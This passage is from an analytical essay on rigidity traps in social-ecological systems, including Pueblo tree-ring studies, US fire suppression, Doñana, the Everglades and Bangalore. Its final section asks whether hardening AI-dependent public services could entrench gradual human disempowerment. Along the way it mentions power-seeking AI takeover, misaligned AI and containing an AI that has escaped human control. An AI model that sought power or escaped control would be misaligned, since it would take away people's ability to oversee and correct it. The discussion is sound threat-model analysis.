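Zuni's later history also counts against the original hypothesis. By 1300 all its people lived in large towns, which would put them at or near the top of the 2008 scale for integration. Yet when they moved again in the late 1300s, into a few towns in the river valley, their institutions survived and there is no recorded loss of population. Hegmon and Peeples's security scores for that move total only 1.0. Living close together evidently did not make change painful there. Hierarchy may matter more. Peregrine, whom Hegmon and Peeples cite, compared 33 ancient societies that had faced climate disasters and found that those with broader political participation were more resilient.

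### Eight centuries of felled trees

Tree rings give a much finer record than 50-year steps, because the outermost ring in a roof beam can show the year in which somebody cut the tree down. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used yearly counts of felled trees as an indirect sign of people's confidence in their way of life. A simple model explains what they were looking for. Let *A* be the average attitude towards change, from −1 if everyone is content to +1 if everyone wants change. Then

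*A(t) = tanh(P + c·A(t − 1) + σξ(t))*

where *P* is how serious people think their problems are, *c* is the pressure to agree with one's neighbours, and *σξ* stands for random shocks such as bad harvests. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. After a small shock, a fraction *c(1 − A²)* of the disturbance remains a year later.

Suppose *c* is 1.5. When people perceive no problems (*P* is 0), attitudes settle at about −0.86 and 39 per cent of a shock remains after a year. When *P* is 0.15, attitudes settle at −0.75 and 65 per cent remains. When *P* is 0.2, they settle at −0.65 and 87 per cent remains. Just above 0.2, the contented state disappears and opinion swings to the other side. Shortly before this happens, people on average still look fairly content, but each year's mood resembles the previous year's more closely than before, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation.

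In the tree-cutting record, autocorrelation rose towards the end of four successive periods between about 500 and the early 1200s. Scheffer and colleagues compared these rises with those in 1,000 randomised versions of each series, and put the probability of such a set arising by chance at 0.0038. Droughts alone do not explain the transformations, since equally bad or worse droughts had passed without a collapse. However, tree-cutting is a distant proxy for attitudes, and the researchers picked the start of each collapse by eye.

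Scheffer and colleagues found little support for another explanation of the rising autocorrelation, that people were becoming more rigid and repeating what they had done the year before. The fluctuations were also growing, which habit alone would probably not produce, and in most periods tree-cutting tended to follow the climate for maize, though only one of these correlations was statistically significant. Because resilience seems to have fallen during each period, their results fit the ordinary adaptive cycle better than a rigidity trap.

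The final emptying of the region in the late 1200s was by far the most dramatic transformation in the series, yet the tree-cutting data show no clear warning sign before it. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the emptying to a severe climatic downturn and outside pressures, but acknowledge that the record may be too short and noisy to show a trend, since it covers only about 60 years after an earlier break in 1217. Their finding seems hard to reconcile with the signal that Spielmann and colleagues reported for Mesa Verde, although settlement sizes and tree-cutting may respond to different things.

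### Testing the adaptive cycle

The rigidity trap is a departure from the adaptive cycle, so it matters whether real systems follow the cycle. Abel, Cumming and Anderies (2006), in *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems*, checked two of the cycle's implications against five collapses in Zimbabwe and New South Wales. If the cycle holds, a collapse should come late in the conservation phase, after resilience has declined.

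| Collapse | Late conservation phase? | Resilience already falling? |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle ranching in south-eastern Zimbabwe, early 1990s | Yes | Yes |
| Wildlife ranches that the Zimbabwean government resettled, 2001 | No | No |
| Aboriginal hunting and gathering after British colonisation | No | No |
| Aboriginal communities on sheep stations, 1930s | No evidence | Yes |
| Sheep farming in New South Wales, 1895–1902 | No, still growing | Yes |

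Only the cattle ranches met both conditions. The hunter-gatherers had no immunity to European diseases and no weapons to match the settlers'. Nothing suggests that their way of life had been weakening beforehand. Abel and colleagues explain the poor fit by saying that outside shocks can strike a region at any stage, and that smaller systems are more exposed to them.

This explanation is reasonable, but it protects the theory from almost any counterexample. Abel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not disprove hypotheses conventionally because their interpretation of history relied partly on judgement and intuition. They also stated the theory differently from Holling. In their introduction, resilience grows through the conservation phase, whereas in *Panarchy* it shrinks. They still found the cycle useful for recognising changes in how a system behaves, but they used political power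 and investment to explain why a particular system collapsed.

Later reviewers found that little had improved. In *Panarchy theory and application* (2014), Allen, Angeler and colleagues, including Holling, conceded that the theory is difficult to test because the processes are so complex. A 2020 review with the same title as the book, *Panarchy*, examined 42 papers closely and found that over half were purely conceptual and most of the rest used qualitative methods. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) reports that nobody has found adaptive cycles empirically. It repeats an earlier judgment that the cycle is a metaphor or thinking tool, and offers a formal model meant to make it testable.

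*The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024), a review of 112 studies, gives the harshest assessment. It concludes that researchers have applied the theory haphazardly, and that no agreed procedure stops them from bending data to fit the expected path. The theory has four phases, none with a fixed length, so a researcher who already knows a region's history can nearly always find a growth phase before the crash. The review proposes a seven-step procedure to make such studies more transparent.

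Some researchers have tried to measure the adaptive cycle, rejecting the charge that it is only a metaphor. In *Computing the adaptive cycle* (2020), Castell and Schrenk set out to calculate potential, connectedness and resilience from data on how the parts of a system interact. They applied the method to a genome, a plant system and Europe's economic crisis. *Measuring system resilience through a comparison of information- and flow-based network analyses* applied it to several decades of data from Greece. Resilience peaked when potential and connectedness were lowest, as the cycle predicts. The largest peak came in the 1980s, between two spurts of growth, but several more appeared in the 2000s, which the study links to Greece's financial turbulence. Because the same explanation is applied to both a lull and a crisis, it still needs to be tested on data that nobody has yet interpreted.

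In 2025, *Novelty, variability, and resilience* applied similar network measures to a marine ecosystem under pressure to identify which phase it was in. This improves on drawing the curve by hand. But sorting a system's history into four phases assumes that the phases exist, so it cannot show that they do. A stronger test would use the measures to predict the next phase and compare that forecast with one from a model without a cycle, such as a steady trend with random shocks.

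Archaeologists could test the link between rigidity and suffering in a similar way, using evidence they already have. For most of the 18 transformations, they could score how rigid the society was beforehand and compare the results with Hegmon and Peeples's security scores, leaving out power differences. The scorers should not know which society they are looking at. This would be hard to arrange because specialists can easily recognise a Hohokam platform mound, but it would be feasible if they worked only from anonymous figures for house plans, burials and settlement sizes.

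## What holds a rigid system in place, and how some have been changed

Measuring how rigid a society was does not explain what kept it rigid. Reformers need to know the cause, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For instance, subsidies for new pumps won't help farmers if a powerful landowner is blocking the change. Several causes often work together, but each should leave different evidence.

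### Costs, power and beliefs

An arrangement has increasing returns when each additional user makes it more worthwhile for the others. Sydow et al. (2009) trace the idea to the economists Paul David, who used it to explain why the QWERTY keyboard has persisted around the world, and Brian Arthur, who built the first formal theory of how increasing returns produce path dependence.

A small example shows how this can trap people. Each of 100 farmers grows either an old crop, which earns 5, or a new one, which earns 8. Each farmer also earns 0.1 for every farmer growing the same crop, themselves included, because buyers and mechanics follow the majority. When everyone grows the old crop, each farmer earns 15. A farmer who switches alone earns only 8.1, although all of them would earn 18 if they switched together. The crops pay equally when 35 farmers grow the new one, so if more than 35 switched,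 the rest would earn more by following them.

If increasing returns are the cause, newcomers who have invested nothing should still choose the established arrangement, and a temporary subsidy that moves enough people at once should have a lasting effect. Researchers also need to show that the alternative is better. Economists dispute whether any rival keyboard is faster than QWERTY, and if none is, QWERTY's survival is not surprising.

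Sunk costs can also hold a system in place because, although money already spent should not affect a decision, the equipment it bought does. For example, a pipeline from a distant river might cost 100 million to build and 6 million a year to run, while local reservoirs would provide the same water for 40 million and 3 million a year. A city with neither should choose the reservoirs, but a city that already has the pipeline would save only 3 million a year by switching and would take more than 13 years to recover the 40 million. This reason to keep the pipeline should weaken as it wears out, and it cannot explain why a city would pay full price for a second one.

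People who benefit from an arrangement may also have the power to protect it. The best evidence of this would be a case where the policy changed after different people gained control of the decision, while costs and technology stayed the same. A lack of open conflict is weak evidence that nobody is protecting the arrangement, because officials can do so by keeping alternatives off the agenda.

Shared beliefs can keep people from seeing alternatives, even ones that would benefit them. One sign of this is that planners have never estimated what another option would cost. Beliefs are hard to separate from interests, since an engineer whose career depends on pipelines may sincerely think that nothing else would work. New evidence should persuade at least the people who have no stake in the outcome. If it does and the policy still doesn't change, power is a likelier explanation than shared belief.

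### Putting out every fire

Managers can also create a trap by suppressing small disturbances. Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, describe how an agency controls some natural fluctuation and at first succeeds. The ecosystem then loses much of its natural variation and becomes more vulnerable to outside shocks. Meanwhile the agency becomes rigid as it concentrates on making its control more efficient, and society comes to depend on that control and demands more of it.

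Forest fire management in the United States is a well-known case of rigidity. After fires burned about three million acres of the northern Rockies in 1910, the Forest Service committed itself to suppression, and from 1935 it aimed to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. The fire historian Steve Pyne (2023) credits this approach with quickly building a national fire service. The approach failed as a universal strategy because nobody could abolish fire, and the fires that escaped the first crews became bigger.

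Some arithmetic shows why. Let fuel in a stand of trees build up by one unit a year, and let any fire burn all of it. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 5 each year, the average fire burns 5 units. If crews put out 95 per cent of these fires, the chance falls to 1 in 100 and the average fire burns 100 units. In the long run, one unit a year burns either way. But if damage rises with the square of the fuel, the average damage per year is

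*E[T²]/E[T] = (2 − p)/p*

where *T* is the number of years between fires and *p* is the yearly chance of one. Damage is then 9 without the crews and 199 with them.

The example of fire suppression fits dry pine forests, where light fires used to be frequent. It fits wet or high-altitude forests less well, because dead wood rots there or fires naturally come centuries apart. Severe fires also happen because governments stopped Indigenous people from burning the land and because the climate has warmed. To isolate the effect of suppression, researchers would have to compare stands that burned in similar weather but had different fire histories.

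Suppression is also hard to stop. Once fuel has built up for decades, the next fire that managers allow to burn may be a disaster, so each year of suppression gives them another reason to continue.

Change began in national parks. In 1963, the Leopold Report, which the interior secretary had requested, identified fire suppression as harmful to wildlife habitat. According to *Federal Forest Fire Policy in the United States* (2005), Sequoia-Kings Canyon National Parks carried out the first prescribed burns on federal land in the West in 1968, and Yosemite followed two years later. The Park Service still put out unwanted fires, so it could test the new policy without giving up suppression.

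The change remains partial. *Systems Thinking and Wildland Fire Management* reports that fire agencies still put out the vast majority of fires while they are small, although more fire may be the key to reducing losses. Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain critical types and ranges of natural variation. The advice is sensible but doesn't specify which variation is critical. A later review, *The Pathology of Command and Control*, finds that even the founding works state the theory inconsistently, which makes it hard to test.

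### Desire, ability and opportunity

Resilience researchers usually attribute traps to a lack of adaptive capacity, as Carpenter and Brock do in their model. But people who are able to change may not want to, or may have no opportunity. The social theorist Jon Elster explains people's actions by their desires, abilities and opportunities. Their actions then affect all three, which is how a trap can reinforce itself.

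The number of professional fishers in Sweden fell by 93 per cent between 1914 and 2012, and those who remained in the Baltic archipelago responded differently to the decline. Two of them wanted change, but only one had a plan that didn't depend on changing the rules. That fisher had always sold some of the catch to tourists, expected the cod boom of the 1980s to end, and opened a family restaurant in 1990. The other represented the local fishers' union and argued for limits on trawling during the boom, but nobody in government listened, and he later discouraged his son from fishing.

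In three villages in South Africa's Eastern Cape, young men wanted to farm, partly because a man who doesn't plough loses respect. To get land they first had to marry, and to marry they needed cattle or money for a bride price. Jobs in the mines and cities used to pay for this, but many of those jobs disappeared after apartheid. Meanwhile, thorny acacias spread over the abandoned fields, which made it more expensive to start ploughing again. A campaign to make farming more attractive would not help these men, because they already want to farm but need money or work to start.

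These portraits of a few individuals cannot show how common each obstacle is. Desires are also hard to observe, and researchers who infer them from behaviour will conclude that people who stayed in a trap wanted to stay. One person's escape may also leave the trap intact. For example, opening a successful restaurant does not help the cod population.

### Doñana: strong enough to block, too divided to change

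The Doñana wetlands lie on the Guadalquivir estuary in south-west Spain, downstream of Seville. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, irrigation and rice farming reduced the marsh by about 80 per cent. In 1969, an international coalition secured a national park that protected some of the remaining marsh. Since then, dams and sluices have let the authorities balance the needs of rice growers, the port of Seville and the wetlands without resolving the conflict between them.

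Mendez, Amezaga and Santamaria argue in *Explaining path-dependent rigidity traps* (2019) that path dependence alone doesn't explain this poor outcome very well. Economists who expect an efficient result tend to attribute such outcomes to chance. Mendez and colleagues think the outcome becomes more predictable when analysts also consider political and economic interests, power, prevailing ideas and the individuals who build new institutions. In Spain, the prevailing idea since the early twentieth century has been that the state should meet demand for water with large public works, which encouraged local bodies to propose more of them. This explanation is plausible, but historians can make almost any outcome look predictable by adding factors afterwards. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted which other estuaries became trapped.

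In 2000, the port authority proposed building a new lock and deepening the river channel from an average of 6.5 metres to 8 so that larger ships could reach Seville. The region's participation council rejected the plan and called for a scientific study. In 2010, Spain's national research council reported that the estuary was already in poor condition and that deep dredging could make it worse. The port authority still pursued the dredging. It had built the lock, which cost 163 million euros and could not pay for itself without the dredging. The river authority included the dredging in its water plans of 2013 and 2016, and the Supreme Court ruled against it both times. The second ruling, in 2019, ended the project.

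Sunk costs therefore help explain the port's behaviour after it built the lock, but not why it built the lock before it had permission to dredge. Opponents used science and the courts to keep conditions from getting worse, but the old arrangement remained in place. Each side could block the others, but none could bring about a joint solution.

There has been some progress on a smaller scale. Alongside a wetland restoration called Doñana 2005, researchers brought agencies with long-standing conflicts to two workshops on adaptive management. In this approach, managers treat policies as experiments and revise them based on the results. The participants agreed on recommendations, but the region is still in its trap. *Disrupting the governance of social-ecological rigidity traps* looks for hope in "latent pluralism", meaning values and ways of knowing that already exist in the region but the dominant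 idea has kept out of decisions.

### The Everglades: a plan without a transformation

After severe floods in 1947, the US Congress authorised a vast system of canals and levees in southern Florida. The region's water now supplies millions of people, and farmers grow sugar and vegetables on its deepest soils with federal economic support. In *Escaping a rigidity trap*, Gunderson, Garmestani and colleagues conclude that the Everglades seem to be in a rigidity trap and doubt how well their managers can adapt to a changing climate. New ideas fail to take hold because of vested capital and power, according to *Everglades* in the Regime Shifts database.

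In the 1990s, Gunderson belonged to an informal group working on the Everglades that met outside the official process, because he thought lawsuits and formal negotiation made the system more rigid. A University of Utah page credits the group's work with leading to a $12 billion restoration plan. Congress authorised the restoration in 2000.

Nine years later, the Everglades restoration had accomplished very little, according to *Why Resilience May Not Always Be a Good Thing* (Zellmer and Gunderson, 2009). The paper compares it with the Grand Canyon, where managers had modest success by combining social and ecological aims and by experimenting. In 1996, for example, they released an artificial flood from Glen Canyon Dam to rebuild sandbanks. Everglades planners, by contrast, separated the ecology from the law and politics. Zellmer and Gunderson also blame the search for consensus, which let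 entrenched interests obstruct progress, and the choice of an agency dominated by engineers to lead the work. More generally, they think American law resists change because it protects the settled expectations of property owners and regulated businesses.

The comparison is useful but uneven. Managers in the Grand Canyon can change the river by opening one dam, whereas those in the Everglades have to deal with cities and farms that have grown up around the canals. Engineers have also completed more work since 2009, including a separate project to restore the Kissimmee River, finished in 2021. This work shows that they can reverse some of the physical damage, but not that control over the region's water has changed hands.

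### Bangalore: new lakes, same river

Bangalore's 200 or so lakes are all artificial. Earlier inhabitants built most of them to catch rain for irrigation, and linked them so that each overflowed into the next. In *Solving Bengaluru's lake, water issues*, Enqvist traces the city's trap to three events in the 1960s: local communities lost control of the lakes, work began on a pipeline from the Cauvery River, and the city gained a single water board.

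The board became very good at delivering river water. As the city grew, builders filled in many lakes and groundwater fell, so more people needed the Cauvery and the city gave the board more money to pump from it. *Against the current* (Enqvist, Tengö and Boonstra, 2016) emphasises the reluctance to abandon earlier investments in infrastructure and skills. Belief also played a part. A brochure for the board's fiftieth anniversary called the Cauvery "the only source of this city's drinking water", although many residents used wells.

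Residents then organised and, under agreements with the municipal authorities, restored and protected five lakes. More than a dozen similar groups formed. Enqvist and colleagues argue that the restored lakes could raise groundwater and relieve the authorities of some monitoring and maintenance. In a study of more than 30 lakes, Enqvist found that restored lakes were more likely to stay healthy where residents were more involved. The groups also questioned the assumption that water had to come from the Cauvery.

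Lele and Sengupta (2018), in *From lakes as urban commons to integrated lake-water governance*, are less hopeful. They surveyed 25 lakes with active citizens' groups and found 20 dry or badly affected by sewage. The city's working treatment plants could handle less than half its sewage, and people beside a lake cannot control what flows in from upstream. These results show that the groups can't solve the problem alone, as Enqvist also says. They don't show that the groups are useless, since residents may be most likely to organise where a lake is in trouble. They are also compatible with Enqvist's finding, which concerns lakes that had already been restored.

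Lele and Sengupta also question the history. In their account, the colonial government took over the irrigation reservoirs in the early twentieth century, decades before work on the Cauvery pipeline began. The old system was also unequal, since the reservoirs typically irrigated less than 20 per cent of a village's farmland, most of which belonged to its elite.

Bangalore still depends on the Cauvery, and in 2024 it opened a fifth stage of the scheme. SEI (2025), an environmental research institute, finds growing problems with water supply, quality and accessibility. The groups have saved some lakes and made an alternative easier to imagine, but the feedback that expands the pipeline continues.

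### Zimbabwe: a transformation undone

The Zimbabwean ranchers who replaced cattle with wildlife changed their system the most. The drought of the early 1980s gave them a reason to change, and they already had an alternative. A 1975 law let landowners profit from wild animals on their land, so ranchers could try hunting and tourism while still keeping cattle. After another severe drought in 1991–92, many gave up cattle altogether.

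The ranchers' conservancies could withstand drought but not a dispute over land. Most of the owners were white, and colonial governments had taken much of the country's farmland from black Zimbabweans. From 2000, the government seized commercial farms and let settlers occupy parts of the conservancies. Walker and colleagues call the regime autocratic, which accurately describes its methods. But the ranchers had transformed what the land produced without changing who owned it, and for a family that received a plot, the resettlement may have been the transformation that mattered.

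### What differed between the cases

| Case | Crisis | Alternative ready | Outside support | Small-scale trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwean ranches | Drought | Wildlife ranching | Favourable law, then a hostile state | Wildlife alongside cattle | Transformation, later partly reversed |
| Bangalore | Water shortage | Local lakes, many polluted | Agreements with the municipality | Five restored lakes | Local gains, same dependence |
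| Everglades | Floods and ecological decline | Restoration plan | Federal law and money | Little by 2009 | Very little by 2009 |
| Doñana | Threat of dredging | Workshop recommendations | Court rulings | Adaptive restoration | Worse state avoided, trap remains |

Every case had some kind of crisis, so a crisis alone doesn't explain which systems escaped the trap. Outside money doesn't explain it either, because the Everglades received the most and remained trapped. Small trials seem to help, but success at five lakes in Bangalore has not changed the city's water supply.

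The ranchers had a different advantage in that they needed little cooperation from anyone who profited from the old arrangement. They owned the land, bore most of the losses from cattle and expected most of the gains from wildlife. In the other three places, change would have left people who could block it worse off. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they raise the unwelcome possibility that the easiest transformations are those that leave existing power relations unchanged. Zimbabwe also shows how vulnerable such a transformation can be.

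### Many centres of decision

Some researchers think polycentric governance, in which several overlapping bodies make decisions, makes traps easier to avoid or leave. If one body keeps a failing policy, another can try something else. Baehler and Biddle (2019) examined two cases by process tracing, which checks whether each step in a proposed causal chain occurred. They tested eight hypotheses about how polycentric governance affects poverty and rigidity traps, and vice versa, and found support for six.

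That result shows that the mechanisms can operate, but two cases are too few to establish how often they do. Baehler and Biddle add that the centres need roughly balanced power, and that at least one must defend both the people who use the resource and the health of the resource.

Even these conditions may not be enough. Bangalore divides its lakes among a municipal corporation, a development authority and several other bodies, while the fisheries department controls the fishing rights. This can leave each body waiting for another to deal with the sewage. Doñana comes close to meeting both conditions, since conservationists had the power to stop the dredging. But the balance of power that kept the estuary from getting worse also helped keep it in its existing state. Having many centres of authority may be better at preventing bad changes than at producing good ones, unless someone can also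 bring the parties to an agreement.

### The case against breaking resilience on purpose

Reformers who deliberately weaken a resilient but harmful system risk hurting the people who depend on it, and those with the least savings usually suffer most if it fails. The Soviet Union was one of Holling's examples of a rigidity trap. When it collapsed, male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, although researchers dispute how much of this was due to the economic reforms.

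Powerful people may also capture the new system. When change is sudden, people who already have money and contacts can act before anyone has written new rules. In 1995, the Russian government let a few well-connected bankers acquire large oil and metal companies cheaply. Zimbabwe's land reform gave plots to many poor families, but senior officials and their allies also obtained farms.

Reformers cannot be sure where a system will settle. The model tax office has only two lasting states, so if it is pushed out of corruption it will become honest. A real country has many possible states, some of them worse than the one it left. Reformers may also mistake a safeguard for an obstacle.

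Defenders of deliberate transformation can reply that leaving a system alone also harms people, who are easier to overlook because the harm is familiar. In Western Australia, decades of delay let salt ruin land that farmers may never recover. This is a reason to compare the harm of changing a system with the harm of leaving it alone, but it doesn't show which is greater in any given case.

Reformers can limit the risk of a failed change by starting small. Zellmer and Gunderson argue that experiments in part of a system need not destabilise the rest, because the whole is resilient enough to absorb a failure. Suppose a reform has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a region 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of losing it 20. Introducing it everywhere at once has an expected value of −2. If one of the region's ten districts tries it first, the trial has an expected value of −0.2. The other nine adopt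 the reform only if it works, which adds an expected 5.4, for a total of 5.2.

This assumes that the other districts resemble the first, that the harm from a failed trial stays local, and that the reform can work on a small scale, which increasing returns may prevent. If only 10 of the 100 farmers tried the new crop, each would earn 9 while their neighbours earned 14, and the trial would wrongly suggest that the old crop was better. In such cases, reformers have to support the trial until enough people have joined, or persuade a large group to switch at the same time.

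The order of reforms matters too. Walker and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who compared good and bad economic transformations and stressed the sequence in which countries build institutions and change economic rules. A government that sets up courts and competition law before it sells state companies makes capture harder, but people who expect to profit from a quick sale will press it not to wait.

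Communities can also discuss possible transformations before a crisis forces one on them. In northern Wisconsin, local people and scientists described four futures for their lake district, ranging from a theme-park economy to a smaller population that reorganised around tribal initiatives. Local media covered the scenarios widely and people argued about them. Walker and colleagues think the scenarios made a complicated choice easier to discuss, but they don't report that the scenarios changed any decision.

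## Could hardening AI-dependent infrastructure entrench a loss of human influence?

US fire agencies put out small fires so reliably that fuel built up, which made suppression hard to stop. Organisations that run essential services with AI may face a similar problem. Engineers harden these services with measures like backup suppliers and failover, which moves work to a spare system when the main one breaks. These measures keep a service running, but they could also preserve an arrangement in which people have lost influence over it. How realistic this worry is depends first on how people might lose influence.

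### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it. Most other accounts of people losing control of AI involve a sudden takeover by a power-seeking system.

The argument starts from the claim that governments, markets and other large institutions now serve human interests fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where an institution already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Losses of influence in one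 area then cause losses in others, as when companies use economic power to shape regulation. If this continues, people end up unable to control resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Institutions pay attention to people because they need them. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from automated companies, it would have less reason to do so, much as Mobutu's regime in Zaire could fund itself with copper revenue and neglect the schools. Citizens could still vote, but their strikes would no longer have any effect.

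### Objections to the scenario

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, finds much of this unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the people who own the capital. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. There would be great inequality among people, but not everyone would be disempowered. Davidson also expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to have truthful AI advisers, so they should see a loss of control coming and be able to prevent it.

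Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI, which pursues goals people did not intend, or end with a few people holding power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than those outcomes.

A defender can reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, who no longer decides how to spend them. Owners who live on dividends depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and if it stops, those who cannot sell their labour have nothing to fall back on. But the monarchy also supports the critics' case, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and deposition, which were obvious at the time.

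This dispute has limited bearing on the question of hardening, because someone who cannot get a welfare decision changed is in much the same position whether the decision lies with an AI system or with the few people who own it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the feedbacks in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario all reinforce the loss of influence, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people who expect to lose jobs or rights often organise, and they may change a technology's course well before the version they fear exists. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends present trends, but it doesn't establish how strong the resistance would be. People may also find little to organise against if a service works well every day while their say in it shrinks.

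### An argument in five premises

Gradual disempowerment and resilience theory together lead to an argument about hardening. "Configuration" here means who or what performs a function, who decides, and who depends on whom.

1. An AI-dependent configuration can serve people well while reducing their influence.
2. It can reinforce itself.
3. Failures are among the occasions on which people revise it.
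4. Hardening removes those occasions, or raises the cost of change.
5. Nothing else keeps a way back open.

If all five are true, hardening the service also entrenches the loss of influence.

For example, a city council might replace its housing-benefit officers with an AI system that decides claims in minutes instead of six weeks. The council might then harden the system by adding a second data centre and contracting a second AI supplier.

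### Good service and lost influence

Applicants in this city are better off by ordinary measures of service. But the officers who used to tell councillors about hard cases have gone, and no councillor understands how the software ranks applicants. Kulveit and colleagues think something similar could happen to whole societies, with people growing richer while their share of influence shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also defines permanent disempowerment in a way that allows for material prosperity.

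AI might also give people more influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites researchers who expect AI to make democratic institutions more transparent and cheaper to monitor, and it mentions new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. If the council turns down an application, AI might give the applicant a clear explanation and help with an appeal, which overworked officers rarely had time to do.

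These are mostly predictions, and the premise is only that good service and lost influence can occur together, which seems hard to deny. It is harder to establish whether they do in a given city because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, researchers still need to develop measures of human influence. One crude measure would be the time between the council's vote to change a rule and the first decisions that comply with the new rule.

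### How dependence could reinforce itself

Kulveit and colleagues describe a feedback loop they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it and employers stop paying for training. The human alternative then gets worse, which makes further automation look more sensible. Bangalore's water board grew in a similar way, since each pipeline extension left local lakes and wells less able to replace the piped supply.

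Reliance on AI is growing in places. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports the AI company Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of its codebase in September and speeds up the development of the next model. This shows how much the company relies on AI, but not whether its engineers could still do the work without it.

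Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that flags possible growths during colonoscopies, and researchers compared the colonoscopies doctors performed without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in results published in 2025. Other things at the clinics may also have changed in those months. Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors could still do the job, though less well.

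Most other work on dependence describes mechanisms without measuring them. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) discuss lock-in through infrastructure, habits of thought and institutions, and warn that AI may erode local and Indigenous knowledge. They draw on a literature review and six interviews, which they present as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the problem is. Grey and Segerie's broad survey of risks, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), includes "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses the idea of increasing returns to analyse AI infrastructure, and recommends evaluating dependencies before they become hard to reverse.

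Switching AI suppliers doesn't bring back the officers who used to decide claims. AI is easier to replace than a pipeline, and a council that dislikes one supplier's model can often switch to another's within months. But a city could have a very competitive market in AI systems and still have no way to decide a claim without one.

A better objection is that people often lose a skill without losing influence. Most drivers can't repair a modern engine, but they still decide where to go. Losing a skill reduces people's influence only if they need it to judge the system's decisions or replace the system. They probably do need the skill of deciding housing benefit claims, because someone who has never decided a claim will struggle to tell a harsh rule from a mistaken one.

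### Whether failures lead to change

A breakdown can reveal an unnoticed dependence. Suppose the council has not yet hardened its system when the system fails for three weeks. Two retired officers come back to help, and in the files they find that the software has been turning down people who care for a disabled relative. This resembles the pulse of adaptive capacity in Carpenter and Brock's model, and drought had a similar effect on the Zimbabwean ranchers.

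However, crises often strengthen the existing arrangement. The fires of 1910 entrenched fire suppression, and water shortages entrenched Bangalore's reliance on its pipeline. More recently, in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world, yet a few months later the company reported a customer retention rate of about 97 per cent.

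People's response to a crisis seems to depend largely on which alternative is ready. The ranchers had already tried wildlife, and the Forest Service already had crews who could fight fires. This counts against the argument about AI, because after an outage the supplier will probably have an upgrade to offer, while the former officers will have found other jobs. Failures are one occasion for revising a system, but if they seldom lead to revision, hardening removes little of value.

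Outages also hurt people before anyone learns from them. In the invented city, three weeks without payments would mean missed rent, and the tenants would learn how harmful dependence can be, rather than the councillors who chose it. Even if the rest of the argument is right, the council has no good reason to let its system fail. At most, it has a reason to look for a safer way to learn the same thing.

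### What hardening removes

Once the council has a second supplier, an outage lasts a few seconds and nobody calls the retired officers. Change also becomes harder, because the council now has two contracts to end, technicians who specialise in connecting the two systems, and two companies with a reason to argue against bringing the work back. Holling and Meffe saw a similar pattern in agencies that controlled nature.

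Some kinds of hardening have the opposite effect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers how society might contain an AI system that has escaped human control, if necessary by restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure. It therefore recommends preparing society to withstand such a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki also list human dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough. A city that can pay housing benefit for a month without AI is better protected against outages and freer to abandon its AI system.

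The premise is therefore too broad. It holds for measures that back up one machine with another, such as the second data centre, but not for those that back up a machine with people. A budget can list both under "resilience", and the first kind is usually cheaper to run.

Hardening also seldom prevents every failure. Two suppliers may rely on the same chips or cloud company, so that both systems stop at once. As with the forest fires, a long quiet period may end in a much larger failure. That could prompt a more serious rethink than a dozen small failures would, but by then the city may have nobody left who knows how to decide a claim.

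### Other ways back

Democracies have other ways to change course. Voters can remove a council, courts can strike down its rules, and contracts expire. The Leopold Report helped change fire policy in American national parks, and Spain's Supreme Court stopped the dredging of the Guadalquivir.

Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to use AI to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegating decisions as permanent disempowerment while people keep the right to decide, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Position* (2026), which argues for "planet-centred" AI, would add a safeguard by treating every deployed system as open to revision.

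Kulveit and colleagues worry that the same process would weaken these means of correction. The safeguards would still exist formally but achieve less. Officials might rely on AI to tell them what the current law is and to draft its replacement. Voters could elect a council that promises to bring back human officers, but the council couldn't keep that promise quickly if nobody knew how to do the work.

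Hardening AI-dependent infrastructure could entrench a loss of human influence where elections, courts and competition have already stopped offering a workable way to regain it. It would matter much less elsewhere, and most democracies today have not reached that stage.

### An illustration with invented numbers

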